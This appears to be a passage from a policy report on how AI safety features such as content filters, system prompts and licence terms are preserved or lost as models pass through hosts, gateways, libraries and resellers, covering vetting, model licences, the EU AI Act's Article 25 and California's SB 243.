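Using safe defaults in official examples would take almost no work. Amazon could change `honor` to `ignore` in its sample policy, and Google could replace `BLOCK_NONE` in its sample for generating images. The evidence that this would help is indirect. Developers copy examples, but no one appears to have measured how often a permissive sample value ends up in a finished app.

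Publishing an identifier for the exact model version would help developers match safety test results to the model that answers their requests. Providers would have to keep the identifiers accurate and repeat their evaluations when the model changes. Gemini behaved differently on two of Google's own services under one version label, so an identifier would also need to cover the filters and any hidden instructions the host adds. A dishonest reseller could still copy the identifier.

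Vetting developers can prevent some misuse. Microsoft requires developers to get approval before turning off filters. Anthropic's vetting is stricter for Claude Mythos Preview, which customers can use only with Anthropic's permission. But restrictions on access can exclude small developers. In May 2026, Foundry offered Claude only to customers with certain enterprise subscriptions and excluded accounts using student or start-up credits, so the maker of a small homework app might not have qualified.

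Ansari notes that identity checks are harder for API customers than for companies that rent computers to train models. Training involves a few large customers and long jobs, whereas an API receives huge numbers of short requests, many of them from other programs. A provider can vet a reseller without learning anything about the reseller's customers. OpenAI cut off the maker of the Kumma teddy bear only after a consumer group had published its tests of the toy, so providers vetting developers at sign-up would also have to ask what they plan to build and who will use it.

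### Contracts and model licences

A model maker's terms can still apply when a developer buys access to the model through another company. Amazon's service terms, as recorded by ConductAtlas, require Bedrock customers to follow the terms of each model's maker. Microsoft makes customers responsible for ensuring that apps built on its OpenAI models follow its code of conduct, even when Microsoft has approved weaker filters. Amazon also restricts attempts to bypass safety features, but ConductAtlas found no precise boundary between forbidden circumvention and an ordinary custom system prompt.

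Contracts bind only the parties that accept them. The volunteer who wrote the library that drops the app's safety identifier may not have accepted any terms, even if the homework app's developer has accepted OpenAI's. Providers also enforce contracts mostly after a breach, by suspending the account once they notice.

Downloadable models come with licences instead. Some forbid certain uses, such as military ones, and many require anyone who builds on the model to pass on the original terms. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, studied whether these terms are passed on when models are reused. They collected licence information for 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. They chose 9,112 popular models and searched GitHub for Python programs that used them. After excluding programs that only mentioned a model in a comment,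 they had 136,375 projects using 6,999 models.

The researchers could classify both licences in 362,424 links between a model and a project. The licences conflicted in 128,568 of these (35.5%). Most conflicts (84.9%) involved an AI-specific licence, which restricts how a model can be used, and a project under a permissive licence, which allows almost any use. Only 0.4% of links from models with an AI-specific licence led to a project with the same kind of licence, compared with 25.3% for copyleft licences, which require people to share derived work on the same terms.

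These rates depend heavily on how the researchers defined a conflict. Two older sets of compatibility rules gave rates of 1.1% and 3.2%. The researchers argue that those rules miss the restrictions in AI licences, which is a good reason to prefer the newer ones. But many of the projects probably download the model when they run, without distributing a copy, so a duty to pass on the licence terms may not apply to them. A permissive licence on a project's own code also doesn't cancel the model's licence.

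Many of the conflicts should be easy to fix, since Jewitt and colleagues' software could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4% of them. Even then, the licence would set terms for users without preventing them from breaking those terms. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) recommends that rights holders who need compliance combine a licence with contracts or gated access. A host could also pass along every licence term and still run the model without a guard model or a content filter.

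### Who is responsible under the EU AI Act?

The EU's AI Act puts most duties on whoever offers a finished AI product, and its strictest rules cover uses it classes as high-risk, such as evaluating what students have learned. If the homework app graded students' work, its developer would probably have to meet those rules, even if a third-party library had dropped a safety feature. A company can also take on these duties by repurposing a general chatbot for a high-risk use, substantially modifying a high-risk system, or putting its own name on one.

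The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* also sets duties for suppliers. When a company turns another firm's AI system into a high-risk one, the original firm must provide technical documentation, explain known limitations and ways the system can fail, and allow access for testing. These duties don't apply if the original firm has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

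Suppliers of models, tools and services used in a high-risk system must also agree in writing with its developer on the information and help they will provide. In such an agreement, the supplier of a commercial gateway could list the safety fields the gateway forwards and promise notice of any change. But the Act exempts publicly available tools under a free and open-source licence, unless they are general-purpose AI models. The translation libraries that Liu and colleagues tested for these losses were all open source, so the exemption would probably cover them.

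Long supply chains make responsibility harder to trace. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, points out that a developer who uses a cloud host has a contract with the host but may have none with the company that made the model. If the model calls an outside web service, the service's owner may not know that a high-risk system is using it. Schnurr also warns that unclear duties could lead suppliers to withhold their products from high-risk uses, including medical ones. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary contract terms to reduce the uncertainty.

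The current text of Article 25 comes from amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amendments also delayed the high-risk deadlines to 2027 and 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), so in December 2026 companies can plan around the new text, but many don't yet have to meet the high-risk requirements. The Act's bans on certain uses of AI already apply, and Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports that two new ones took effect on 2 December. The bans also cover open-source systems, according to Latham & Watkins' *Deciphering the EU AI Act*.

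A homework app that only answers questions would probably not be high-risk, so Article 25 would not require its developer and gateway to sign anything. The AI Office is solely responsible for supervising systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group makes both, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. That description fits ChatGPT, but not an independent developer's app that uses an OpenAI model.

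### California's law on companion chatbots

California's Senate Bill 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Its duties fall on the operator, meaning whoever makes the chatbot available to people in the state. Operators must have a procedure to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, and the procedure must include referring users to crisis services. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user to take a break at least every three hours and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images.

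For a chatbot built on someone else's model, the operator would normally be the company that offers the finished product. If a gateway dropped the system prompt that told the model to give a helpline number, the operator would still have to comply with the law. Anyone harmed by violations can sue for at least $1,000 for each one. This gives operators a reason to test what users receive rather than rely on the gateway's documentation.

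The law covers only part of the problem. A plain homework tutor may not count as a companion, and the rules for minors apply only when the operator knows the user's age. The law also doesn't require library or gateway developers to preserve any particular field.

### False blocks, open software and resellers

Server-side filters can block legitimate work. AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* lists police analysts reading threats, health workers processing notes from a crisis, and moderators reviewing users' reports as examples. AWS advises customers to check whether the model maker's policy permits the work and then test several models on their own data. This may solve the problem, but a hospital might have to choose a model that will answer over one that is more accurate.

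A filter can interfere with another safety feature. Elhanafy (2025) asked on Microsoft's forum how to build an AI agent that would detect signs of self-harm and respond with a custom procedure. Even with the self-harm filter at its lowest level of blocking, the agent sometimes failed to follow its instructions or finish its reply. This is one developer's report, and the filter may not explain every failure. Microsoft has a mode that returns warnings without blocking, which would suit this kind of app, but customers need approval to use it for self-harm content. Faster approval for such cases would be better than removing the default filter for everyone.

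Nobody can force every open-source project to keep a safety feature. The EU exempts many open-source tools from the duty to sign agreements, and anyone can modify a library and publish the result. Most accidental losses can be fixed without force, however. Within about two weeks, maintainers had voluntarily fixed seven of the faults that Liu and colleagues reported. Legal duties on the company that offers the finished app can also influence open-source software indirectly, because they give that company a reason to choose a library that passes conformance tests.

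Strict rules could push some developers towards shadow APIs, which already attract people who can't use official services. Ansari cites a related argument that restricting access to downloadable models, without controls on hardware, moves the risk elsewhere. But there is little evidence on how many developers would switch because of a content filter. The Dutch bank ruled out one route to Claude, and nothing suggests that it turned to an unofficial one. Rules that shut small developers out completely seem most likely to push them to shadow APIs. A default filter that developers can adjust, with a quick way to apply for more freedom, gives them less reason to leave official services.
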